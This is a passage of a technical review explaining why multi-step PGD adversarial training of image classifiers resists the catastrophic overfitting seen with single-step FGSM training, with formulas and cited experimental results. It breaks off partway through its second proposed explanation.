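# Why multi-step adversarial training resists catastrophic overfitting

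## Single-step training, multi-step training and the collapse

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to raise the classifier's error. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Even a crude attack can sharply reduce the accuracy of a network that hasn't been trained this way. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the ordinary way to recognise handwritten digits. It recognised 99.2% of the test digits, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack that changed each pixel's value by up to 30% of its range.

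Adversarial training defends a network by computing adversarial examples against its current weights for each batch of training images, then adjusting the weights to classify those examples correctly. The program can compute the examples quickly in one step or more carefully in several. With single-step training, the network can lose nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks partway through an apparently healthy run, often within a single pass over the data. It still classifies the single-step examples as well as before or better. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, or the collapse. It rarely happens in multi-step training, and researchers do not agree on why.

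### A maximisation inside a minimisation

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, and nearly all later work uses their form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big)$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, *f* is the network with weights θ, *L* is the loss (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse), and δ is the change to the image. The condition under the "max" sets the budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each number up or down by at most 8. The permitted changes therefore form a box with 3,072 dimensions, and at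 each corner every number has moved by the full budget.

The inner maximisation is the search within that box for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, carried out on whatever the inner search returns. Finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable for networks of this size, so every practical method puts an approximate attack in its place. If *A* stands for that attack, training in fact minimises

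$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; L\big(f_\theta(x + A(x, y, \theta)),\, y\big)$$

The weights θ appear twice in this loss. They determine how the network classifies the attacked image, and they also affect the attacked image itself, because the attack follows the network's gradients. The loss can become small either because the network has become robust or because the attack no longer produces harmful changes, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these cases.

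### One step and several

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The formula comes from treating the loss near *x* as linear, so that the loss at *x* + δ is roughly the loss at *x* plus the sum of each pixel's change times the gradient at that pixel. That sum is largest when every pixel moves the full distance ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, so FGSM always jumps to a corner of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that this jump is guaranteed to find the maximum loss in the box if the gradient is constant throughout it, a condition called local linearity. If the gradient changes direction inside the box, the corner may be a poor choice,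 and the loss there can even be lower than at *x*.

A variant begins from a random point η in the box, with each pixel's change drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, and takes one step of size α from there:

$$\delta = \Pi\big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta), y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for clipping, which brings any change beyond ±ε back to that limit. The step size determines how many pixels end at the limit. With ε = 8/255 and a step of 10/255, about five pixels in eight end at the edge of their range and the rest stop inside it. A step of 16/255 moves every pixel to the edge, whatever its starting point, so the attack again produces only corners of the allowed region.

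Projected gradient descent with *k* steps (PGD-k) repeats this move and computes a fresh gradient each time:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t), y))\big), \qquad t = 0, \dots, k-1$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2/255 from a random start. PGD recomputes the gradient at each point it reaches, so later steps can correct earlier ones. When the researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the runs ended at different places in the box but at very similar losses, which gave them a reason to trust the result as an approximation of the true maximum. Evaluators therefore usually measure robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that a network still classifies correctly, by running PGD with 10, 20 or 50 steps, often from several starts, or by using AutoAttack,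 a standard set of strong attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images is called clean accuracy.

The compute an attack requires grows with the number of gradients it needs. Each attack step takes one backward pass through the network to the image, and the weight update takes one more.

| Training method | Gradients for the attack | Gradients for the weights | Total per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
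| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| FGSM with random start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| PGD-7 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Measured times follow the count closely. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) needed 25.4 seconds for one pass over CIFAR-10 (an epoch) with single-step training and 104.9 seconds with PGD-7, a ratio of 4.1, close to the 4 expected from the table. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compares more than twenty fast methods, reports 33 minutes for a full FGSM run on CIFAR-10 and 116 minutes for a PGD run. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the FGSM run takes about two and a quarter hours and the PGD run almost eight. People keep using single-step training because it saves this time, even though it is known to be prone to failure.

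### The return of single-step training

For some years most researchers considered single-step training useless except at small budgets. Mądry and colleagues had tried it and found that at larger budgets the network overfitted to the FGSM examples and had no robustness against PGD. They blamed the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces, and noted that at small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. Some of the explanations now in dispute develop these two ideas.

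Wong, Rice and Kolter revisited single-step training in 2020, prompted by "free" adversarial training, a method by Shafahi and colleagues that updates the image perturbations and the weights from the same gradient. Free training takes full-size single steps, much like FGSM, yet its networks resisted PGD. One difference is that free training begins each step from the previous perturbation instead of from zero. When a new batch arrives, that perturbation was computed for other images, so there is little reason to think it a good starting point. They therefore guessed that any nonzero start would work, and tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an 18-layer network. They measured robust accuracy using 50-step PGD with ten random starts.

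| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 training, for comparison | several small steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

With a random start and some standard tricks for speeding up training, Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes on one graphics card. They described the method as being as effective as PGD training, but in their own table the best single-step result is more than four points below PGD-7 when both use the same accelerations. It matches only the older PGD figure of 45.8%, which came from a different network and a weaker test. The more interesting results are the two runs with 0% robust accuracy,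 one that starts from the unaltered image and one that starts at random but takes a step long enough to reach the corners of the allowed perturbation region. Clean accuracy does not reveal either failure.

A random start delays catastrophic overfitting but does not prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that, with the recommended step of 1.25 times the budget, it raised the largest budget at which single-step training works on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Longer training can also lead to collapse. In the 200-epoch runs reported in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021), plain FGSM training collapsed at around epoch 30 and the random-start version at around epoch 180, while PGD-7 training stayed stable to the end. A 30-epoch test can therefore miss a collapse that would happen later in training.

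### What counts as a collapse

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting and described it as a sudden drop to 0% accuracy under PGD, even on the training images. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, defined it without reference to FGSM. When a network trained with attack A collapses, its accuracy under A suddenly rises and its accuracy under a stronger attack B suddenly falls, on both training and test images. The network has overfitted to the attack, rather than to a set of images as in ordinary overfitting. The paper also reports the same failure with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack built on a different principle from FGSM, so the failure is not specific to FGSM's sign formula.

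A numerical rule is more useful for counting collapses across many runs. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, counts a run as collapsed when PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and then stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy on those images remains above 30%. The FGSM condition excludes runs in which the network has stopped working altogether.

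In Pan's example, a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In a rerun with more frequent checkpoints, the fall took about 75 batches. The network still resisted FGSM throughout, so training loss and training accuracy would not have revealed the problem. In a similar run, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw FGSM accuracy jump, from 43.5% to 86.7%, as PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% at around epoch 23. Until then, FGSM had been almost as strong an attack as PGD, since the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%.

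The epoch at which training collapses varies with the setup. For plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report collapse at epoch 13, Pan at epochs 19 to 21 over three runs, Andriushchenko and Flammarion at epoch 23, and Xie and colleagues at epoch 30. These numbers do not contradict each other, because the learning-rate schedules and batch sizes differ, but for the same reason a safe stopping point cannot be taken from another paper.

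Published accuracy tables can also hide the collapse. Pan and Yao list FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 43.0% under PGD-10, but their benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so a network that later fell to zero is listed with its earlier accuracy. Wong and colleagues used a similar precaution during training: they ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stopped when accuracy dropped. The run, which would otherwise have ended at zero robust accuracy, kept 38.86%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because the network had not finished learning. Without such precautions, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0.00% robust accuracy after FGSM training and 50.48% after PGD-10 training, over five runs at 8/255.

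### A slower decline that multi-step training does suffer

Multi-step training has its own overfitting problem, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. It can be confused with catastrophic overfitting because the names are similar. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 for 200 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

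Robust overfitting differs from the collapse in speed and size, but more sharply in where the damage shows. In robust overfitting, the network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images, under the same attack that training uses. After a collapse, the network fails even on its own training images when the attack uses more steps. A stronger attack on the training set can therefore detect a collapse but not robust overfitting.

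Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting can also occur separately. Rice and colleagues found that random-start FGSM training with a step of 10/255 eventually collapsed under their long schedule. When they shortened the step to 7/255, the collapse disappeared but robust overfitting remained, with robust accuracy declining from 46.3% at its best to 40.2% at the end. Similarly, multi-step training resists catastrophic overfitting, the sudden failure against stronger attacks, but may still lose several points of robust accuracy to the slow decline.

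### One step against two

How many extra steps does the protection require? At the usual budget, apparently one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, trained the same kind of 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with FGSM, PGD-2, PGD-4 and PGD-8, and tracked accuracy under a seven-step attack after every epoch. FGSM training collapsed at epoch 19. None of the others did, and more steps gave higher robust accuracy. CIFAR-100, a version of the task with a hundred classes, showed the same pattern. By Wang and colleagues' count, two-step training costs only half as much again as FGSM training. (Two steps are not a guarantee: at larger budgets PGD-2 training collapses as well.)

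PGD-2 clearly avoids the collapse in this comparison, but the cause is unclear because switching from FGSM to PGD-2 changes several things at once, and any of them might be responsible. In their setup, FGSM takes one step of 8/255 from the unaltered image, while PGD-2 takes two steps of 4/255 from a random point. Each step is half as long, and the second gradient is computed at the point the first step reached. Two steps of 4/255 move a pixel by at most 8/255, so a pixel that starts in one half of its range cannot reach the far edge of the other half, and many training examples lie inside the box instead of at a corner. The perturbation is also harder to predict from the image.

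Which property of the extra steps, then, does the protecting? Five answers are in contention, and they do not all exclude each other.

1. Short steps with fresh gradients keep the attack accurate when the loss begins to curve inside the box, which is the point at which Andriushchenko and Flammarion see the single long step fail.
2. Multi-step attacks also train the network on the inside of the perturbation range, and so prevent the distorted state that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe in summarising work by Kim and colleagues, where small changes fool the network and larger ones do not.
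3. Multi-step training produces fewer abnormal adversarial examples, meaning training examples whose loss falls after the attack step that was meant to raise it, which earlier work reviewed in *SORA* (2026) identifies as a source of the collapse.
4. Extra steps deprive the network of a shortcut, namely classifying an attacked image by the perturbation itself, much as a network with a hidden backdoor responds to its trigger, a parallel that *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) develops.
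5. The multi-step loss rises when the weights drift away from a robust solution and so pushes them back, whereas the single-step loss, by Pan's measurements, barely changes along the way.

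## First explanation: smaller steps keep the attack accurate

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear. If the loss curves inside the perturbation box, one full-size step can overshoot the points where the loss is high, while an attack that takes shorter steps is less affected. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed this explanation in 2020. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues describe a sudden change in local linearity as the most common explanation for catastrophic overfitting.

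### What a single step can guarantee

Let *g* be the gradient of the loss at the image *x*, with one component for each of the *d* pixel values. If the loss is exactly linear inside the box, then

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + g\cdot\delta = L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each term of the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Since δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε, the largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, and the attacker reaches it by setting δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). Adding up the terms gives

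$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|g_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

This is the FGSM perturbation, so on a linear loss extra steps cannot make the attack any stronger.

Suppose instead that the gradient changes inside the box, but at a limited rate β, so that between any two points *u* and *v* in the box the gradients differ by at most β times the distance between the points (β is then a Lipschitz constant of the gradient). A standard result from calculus limits how far the real loss can depart from the linear forecast:

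$$\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-g\cdot\delta\big| \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{\beta d\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, so the perturbation's squared length is exactly dε², the largest value the budget allows. With a budget of 8/255, no value moves by more than about 3% of its range, but because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, the corner FGSM reaches is 1.74 units from the image when each value runs from 0 to 1.

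Now split the same distance into *K* steps of length ε/K and recompute the gradient before each one. The error of one step is at most βd(ε/K)²/2, and *K* such errors add up to

$$K\cdot\frac{\beta d}{2}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\beta d\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

The bound also shows when a step is certain to raise the loss. Before clipping, a sign step of length α has a forecast gain of α‖g‖₁, and curvature can reduce that gain by at most βdα²/2. The loss must therefore rise if ‖g‖₁ is larger than βdα/2. Halving α doubles the curvature β that this condition allows. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, PGD-2 takes steps of ε/2 and PGD-10 takes steps of ε/5, so the condition allows them two and five times as much curvature as FGSM.

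This worst-case bound compares the loss with a forecast rather than with the true maximum, so it doesn't prove that PGD finds the worst example in the box. In practice, PGD-10 takes ten steps of ε/5, which can cover 2ε in total rather than ε. The summed error bound is then two fifths of the one-step bound instead of one tenth.

A more basic difficulty is that most of these networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps where the pieces meet, so no finite β holds exactly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue from a Taylor expansion, which has the same problem, so they tested the argument on real networks. They started with perturbations at corners of the box and set a growing share of their pixel values to zero, which reduced the Euclidean length but kept the largest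 change at ε. Over 512 test images, the error of the linear forecast depended strongly on this length, in both an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one. The error was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random corners. The smooth bound is only a guide for ReLU networks, but the trend it gives seems to be correct.

### A loss that bends along the attack direction

A small example shows how a full step can fail. Let *t* be the distance travelled along one attack direction, in units of ε, and let the loss be

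$$\text{loss}(t) = 1 + 2t - 3t^2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At the original image the loss is 1 and its slope is 2, so a linear forecast puts the loss at 3 after a full step. The actual loss rises to a peak of about 1.33 at *t* = 1/3, then falls to 0 at *t* = 1. An attack that always moves uphill by a fixed step behaves as follows.

| Step length | Points visited | Loss at those points |
|---|---|---|
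| 1 (one step) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0.75 | 0, 0.75, 0, 0.75, … | 1, 0.81, 1, 0.81, … |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, … | 1, 1.25, 1, 1.25, … |
| 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, … | 1, 1.31, 1.25, 1.31, … |

The full step takes the loss from 1 to 0, which makes the attacked image easier to classify than the original. Steps of 0.25 settle between *t* = 0.25 and *t* = 0.5, where the loss is at least 1.25. Two steps of 0.5 end where they began, so they gain nothing, but they avoid *t* = 1, where the loss is 0. Steps of 0.75 jump back and forth and never raise the loss above its starting value, even though the attack recomputes the gradient each time. The steps must therefore also be short compared with the bend, and PGD training can indeed collapse when they are too long.

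A single full step produces an example at *t* = 1, where the loss is already 0, so the weight update has nothing to correct there. It produces no examples near the bump around *t* = 1/3, where the network is weakest, but quarter steps do. The weight update then lowers the loss near the bump, which also makes it straighter. If this account is right, multi-step training keeps removing curvature as well as coping with it. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) offers some support, reporting that the loss surface becomes increasingly linear as the number of PGD steps in training goes up.

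### Gradient alignment before and after the collapse

To follow linearity during training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Alignment is 1 when the gradient keeps the same direction throughout the box and about 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. In their FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch that PGD accuracy fell to zero. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations also dropped in that epoch, and the two attacks, which had mostly pushed pixels the same way, became almost unrelated. In PGD-10 training, alignment declined gradually.

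The 18-layer network had an alignment of 0.85 before any training. They also proved that, for a randomly initialised network with a single convolutional layer and enough filters and image patches, alignment cannot fall below 0.5, whatever the budget. For small budgets, their bound is close to 1. This helps to explain why FGSM training works for a while, since one step fails only after training has changed the network.

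They then looked for what it learns, using a network small enough to inspect. It had one convolutional layer with four 3 × 3 filters, and they trained it with FGSM at 10/255. It collapsed at around epoch 6, in the same pattern as the deep network, so the failure doesn't require depth or a huge number of weights. One of the four filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector known to amplify pixel noise. From then on, this filter and its outgoing weights grew, and the filter came to dominate the network's output.

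On an unaltered image, the Laplace-like filter gave mostly negative values, which the ReLU units turned to zero. Random noise of at most 10/255 made nearly half of those values positive. This switched on many units that had been off, and because the gradient passes only through active units, it now pointed in a completely different direction. When the researchers set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse. They conclude that a single filter can cause catastrophic overfitting. However, the experiment directly links the filter only to the loss of linearity and doesn't show how much robustness would return without it. The researchers could not identify particular filters responsible in deep networks.

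### Why a random start helps a little

Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by varying the training examples, so that they no longer all lie at corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion rejected this, partly because PGD training worked equally well when they pushed each finished example out to a corner. They attribute the benefit to shorter perturbations. For a random start and a step of length α, they proved that

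$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2-\tfrac{1}{6\varepsilon}\alpha^3}$$

In high dimensions the bound is nearly exact. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, it is 0.89√d·ε, the length of a plain FGSM perturbation with a step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. With a step of 2ε, it is the full √d·ε. Wong and colleagues' random-start run with this larger step (16/255) ended with zero robust accuracy.

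If perturbation length is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step and no randomness should do as well as random-start FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this at 8/255 over five seeds, stopping each run before any collapse. FGSM reached 36.35% robust accuracy with the full step and 45.35% with a step of 7/255, while random-start FGSM reached 45.60%. So in this test, randomness added almost nothing beyond what the shorter step achieved. A shorter step has a drawback at larger perturbation budgets, because training never includes perturbations as large as those the network will face.

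The formula measures the perturbation from the original image, but the attack takes its gradient at the random starting point. Measured from that point, the average squared movement of a pixel value after clipping is α² − α³/(3ε). This is 0.91ε² for the recommended step and 1.33ε² for a step of 2ε, compared with ε² for plain FGSM. The recommended step still moves pixels the least, but its advantage over plain FGSM is smaller than under the original formula.

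Other results fit this explanation less well. De Jorge and colleagues later avoided the collapse with perturbations longer than FGSM's, by adding noise without clipping, so length alone can't determine whether training collapses. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start hurt. At 6/255, random-start training collapsed at around epoch 3 and finished with 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM finished with 20.6%. They didn't repeat these compute-heavy runs over several seeds, so it may have been bad luck, but if shorter perturbations were the explanation, the random start should have helped.

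### GradAlign

A correlation between lost linearity and lost robustness could arise in several ways. A better test is to keep the loss linear by force and see whether the collapse still happens. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this with GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

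The penalty depends only on the angle between the two gradients and is zero when they point the same way. Its weight λ is 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. The attack is still a single full step. The main comparison, on CIFAR-10 with five runs per method and no early stopping, gave the following robust accuracy under 50-step PGD.

| Training method | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
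| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets. It also worked at 32/255, a task so hard that even clean accuracy was only 23%, and in training runs of up to 200 epochs at 8/255. At 16/255, the collapse returned when the penalty weight λ was too small. AutoAttack lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 44.54%, about the drop expected of a robust network, so the penalty wasn't merely masking gradients from PGD.

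In the PGD-2 rows, training doesn't collapse at 8/255, and GradAlign brings no benefit. At 16/255, some PGD-2 runs evidently collapse, since the results vary by 14 points around their average, and adding GradAlign raises that average from 9.92% to 29.80%. We would expect this if two half-length steps tolerate more curvature than one full step but still have a limit.

GradAlign is less attractive as a practical method. Its penalty contains gradients with respect to the image, which training has to differentiate again with respect to the weights. This double backpropagation makes training about three times as slow as with FGSM. PGD-2 takes less compute than GradAlign and is slightly more robust at 8/255. GradAlign is useful mainly at large perturbation budgets, or as an experiment.

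Other penalties also work, up to a point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined FGSM with a penalty on the length of the gradient and, separately, with an older curvature penalty called CURE, which compares the gradients at the image and at its FGSM example. Both prevented the collapse at 8/255, with 46.69% and 47.25% robust accuracy respectively. At 16/255, CURE still prevented it, with 25.38%, while the gradient-length penalty gave an unstable 13.64%. However, when they used GradAlign without training on FGSM examples, the network gained little robustness. This makes sense because a perfectly linear loss can still be steep. Linearity keeps the attack accurate, but the network still has to train on the examples the attack finds to become robust.

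### A cheaper penalty on curvature

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed ELLE to obtain the same effect without double backpropagation. For each image the program draws two random points in the box, *a* and *b*, and a third point *c* on the straight line between them, a fraction *s* of the way from *a* to *b*. If the loss is linear, its value at *c* must be the matching average of its values at the ends. ELLE penalises the squared difference:

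$$E_{\text{lin}} = \big(L(c) - (1-s)\,L(a) - s\,L(b)\big)^2$$

For a smooth loss, the difference inside the brackets is approximately s(1−s)/2 times the second derivative along the line, up to sign, so the penalty acts directly on curvature. The penalty requires the loss at three extra points and uses more memory, but it needs no gradients with respect to the image. On CIFAR-10, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured training times of 5.06 minutes for FGSM, 6.29 for ELLE and 15.89 for GradAlign.

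ELLE avoided the collapse at every budget tested on CIFAR-10, up to 26/255, including under a 200-epoch schedule. An adaptive version leaves the penalty off until E_lin jumps well above its recent values, then switches it on and lets it fade. It also avoided the collapse, so a network can apparently do without the penalty for much of its training. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, ELLE reached 42.78% accuracy, the adaptive version 44.32% and GradAlign 44.66%, against 46.95% for PGD-10. At 16/255, all three were at around 18%, and PGD-10 was at 24.77%. Keeping the loss straight therefore prevents the collapse but still leaves accuracy below that of multi-step training, by 2 to 4 points at 8/255 and about 7 points at 16/255.

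*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) introduces another penalty based on the error of the linear approximation. The method also rescales the attack step, so its success is harder to attribute to linearity alone.

### Tiny gradient components and the sign operation

Another weakness of FGSM is that taking the sign discards the size of each gradient component, so a pixel value whose gradient is almost zero moves as far as one with a large gradient. If the loss is curved, this move adds as much to the error bound as any other but adds almost nothing to the predicted increase in loss. The move is harmless on a linear loss because it barely changes the loss. Its direction is also unreliable, because a slight change in the weights can flip the sign of a tiny component and send the pixel from one end of its range to the other.

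Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) argue in *ZeroGrad* that these fragile components drive the collapse. They point out that robust networks tend to have many near-zero gradient components, which would explain why the failure comes late in training. When the collapse happened in their runs, the FGSM perturbations of the same images changed abruptly between epochs, and so did some of the network's filters. When they set the smallest 35% of the gradient components to zero, the jump in the perturbations disappeared.

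Their mathematical argument is weaker than these measurements. They differentiate the attack with respect to the weights. Because the sign function jumps at zero, this derivative can become infinite, and from this they infer a huge weight update. But ordinary FGSM training treats the adversarial example as fixed and never differentiates through the attack, so it's not clear why its updates would need to balance that infinite term.

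ZeroGrad starts from a random point, computes the gradient, and sets the smallest components for each image to zero before taking the sign. Pixel values whose components were zeroed stay at their random positions, and the rest move to the edge of their range. A variant, MultiGrad, computes gradients at three random points and keeps only the components whose sign is the same at all three. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ZeroGrad reached 47.55% robust accuracy and MultiGrad 47.85%, about the same as GradAlign. Training took 22.6 minutes with ZeroGrad, 43.9 with MultiGrad, 87.9 with GradAlign and 33.8 with PGD-2.

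ZeroGrad shortens the perturbation, which already helps on its own, but it also matters which pixels move. Golgooni and colleagues found that at the end of training, ZeroGrad moved each pixel value by 6.49/255 on average. Random-start FGSM moved it by 5.95/255 with a step of 8/255 and by 6.78/255 with a step of 10/255, but no step length brought its robust accuracy close to ZeroGrad's. But on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ZeroGrad had to discard 70% of the gradient components and still reached only 39.42% robust accuracy, against 47.28% for PGD-2. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) report in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* that ZeroGrad only moves the collapse to larger perturbation budgets.

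### Is lost linearity a cause or a description?

This explanation arguably comes close to restating the problem. After a collapse, PGD fools the network but FGSM does not. The two attacks can differ only if the gradient changes inside the box, so a collapsed network must be non-linear there, whatever caused the collapse. The fall in alignment from 0.95 to 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that non-linearity caused the collapse when it occurs in the same epoch as the fall in robustness.

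Pan finds that the FGSM and PGD directions drift apart over 200 to 300 batches before robustness falls, which is weak evidence that curvature causes the collapse. The penalties GradAlign, CURE and ELLE provide stronger evidence. They measure curvature in different ways, and each prevents the collapse while the attack remains a single full step. This would be unlikely if curvature were only a by-product.

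Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, nevertheless give a reason for doubt. They first simplified GradAlign by aligning the network's outputs at the two points instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. Then they dropped the alignment and kept only the random noise on the image, which also prevented the collapse. Aligning the gradients is therefore not the only method that works. The noise could still work by smoothing the loss, since training on noisy images encourages the network to respond less sharply to noise. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the need for GradAlign's specific method than against the role of curvature.

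*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports that linearity fell in a simple network without a matching loss of robustness, which suggests that high linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary. This is compatible with the error bound, because a curved loss makes FGSM fail only if the curvature is large relative to the gradient and lies along the attack direction. A linearity measure averaged over random directions can fail to distinguish this harmful curvature from the harmless kind.

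Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that earlier work had not found why the network becomes so non-linear. To look for the reason, they added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image. The pattern depended on the image's class and was about as strong as the attack budget. FGSM training then collapsed at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, where it is stable on the original images. During training, they measured the curvature of the loss as its sharpest bend around an image, averaged over 100 training images.

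Curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it shot up at around epoch 8, when the network collapsed, and ended 100 times as high as under PGD. Training on the original CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 showed the same two phases. When the researchers removed the overlap between the added patterns and the image content, so that the network did not have to combine the two, curvature stayed low under both methods and no network collapsed at any setting they tried.

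Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues infer that the network's loss becomes more curved because the network has to combine different kinds of features to become robust. If so, the data cause the curvature to start rising whichever attack is used, and the rise then makes FGSM ineffective. Multi-step attacks still work while the loss is moderately curved, so they continue to supply training examples that push the curvature down. The first explanation therefore explains why PGD training survives the rise better than it explains why the rise begins.

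Multi-step attacks probably have to limit the curvature of the loss from early in training, because even short steps evidently become inaccurate once the loss is curved enough. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added class patterns to ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in a hundred classes, and trained networks on it with FGSM at 4/255. Some of the collapsed networks also resisted PGD, and only AutoAttack showed that they were not robust.

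## Second explanation: multi-step attacks also train the inside of the perturbation range

A plain FGSM example moves every pixel value by the full budget ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes in the same direction. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, argue that this fixed size, rather than the direction of the perturbation, causes catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to classify an image correctly at the edge of the perturbation range but can still misclassify it halfway there. PGD finds these intermediate points, which FGSM skips.

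### Right at the edge, wrong in between

Kim and colleagues call this state decision boundary distortion. They measure it on the images that the network classifies correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and count how many of these it gets wrong somewhere along the way. With *s* for the sign of the loss gradient at *x*, and *f*(*x*) for the class that the network chooses, the measure is

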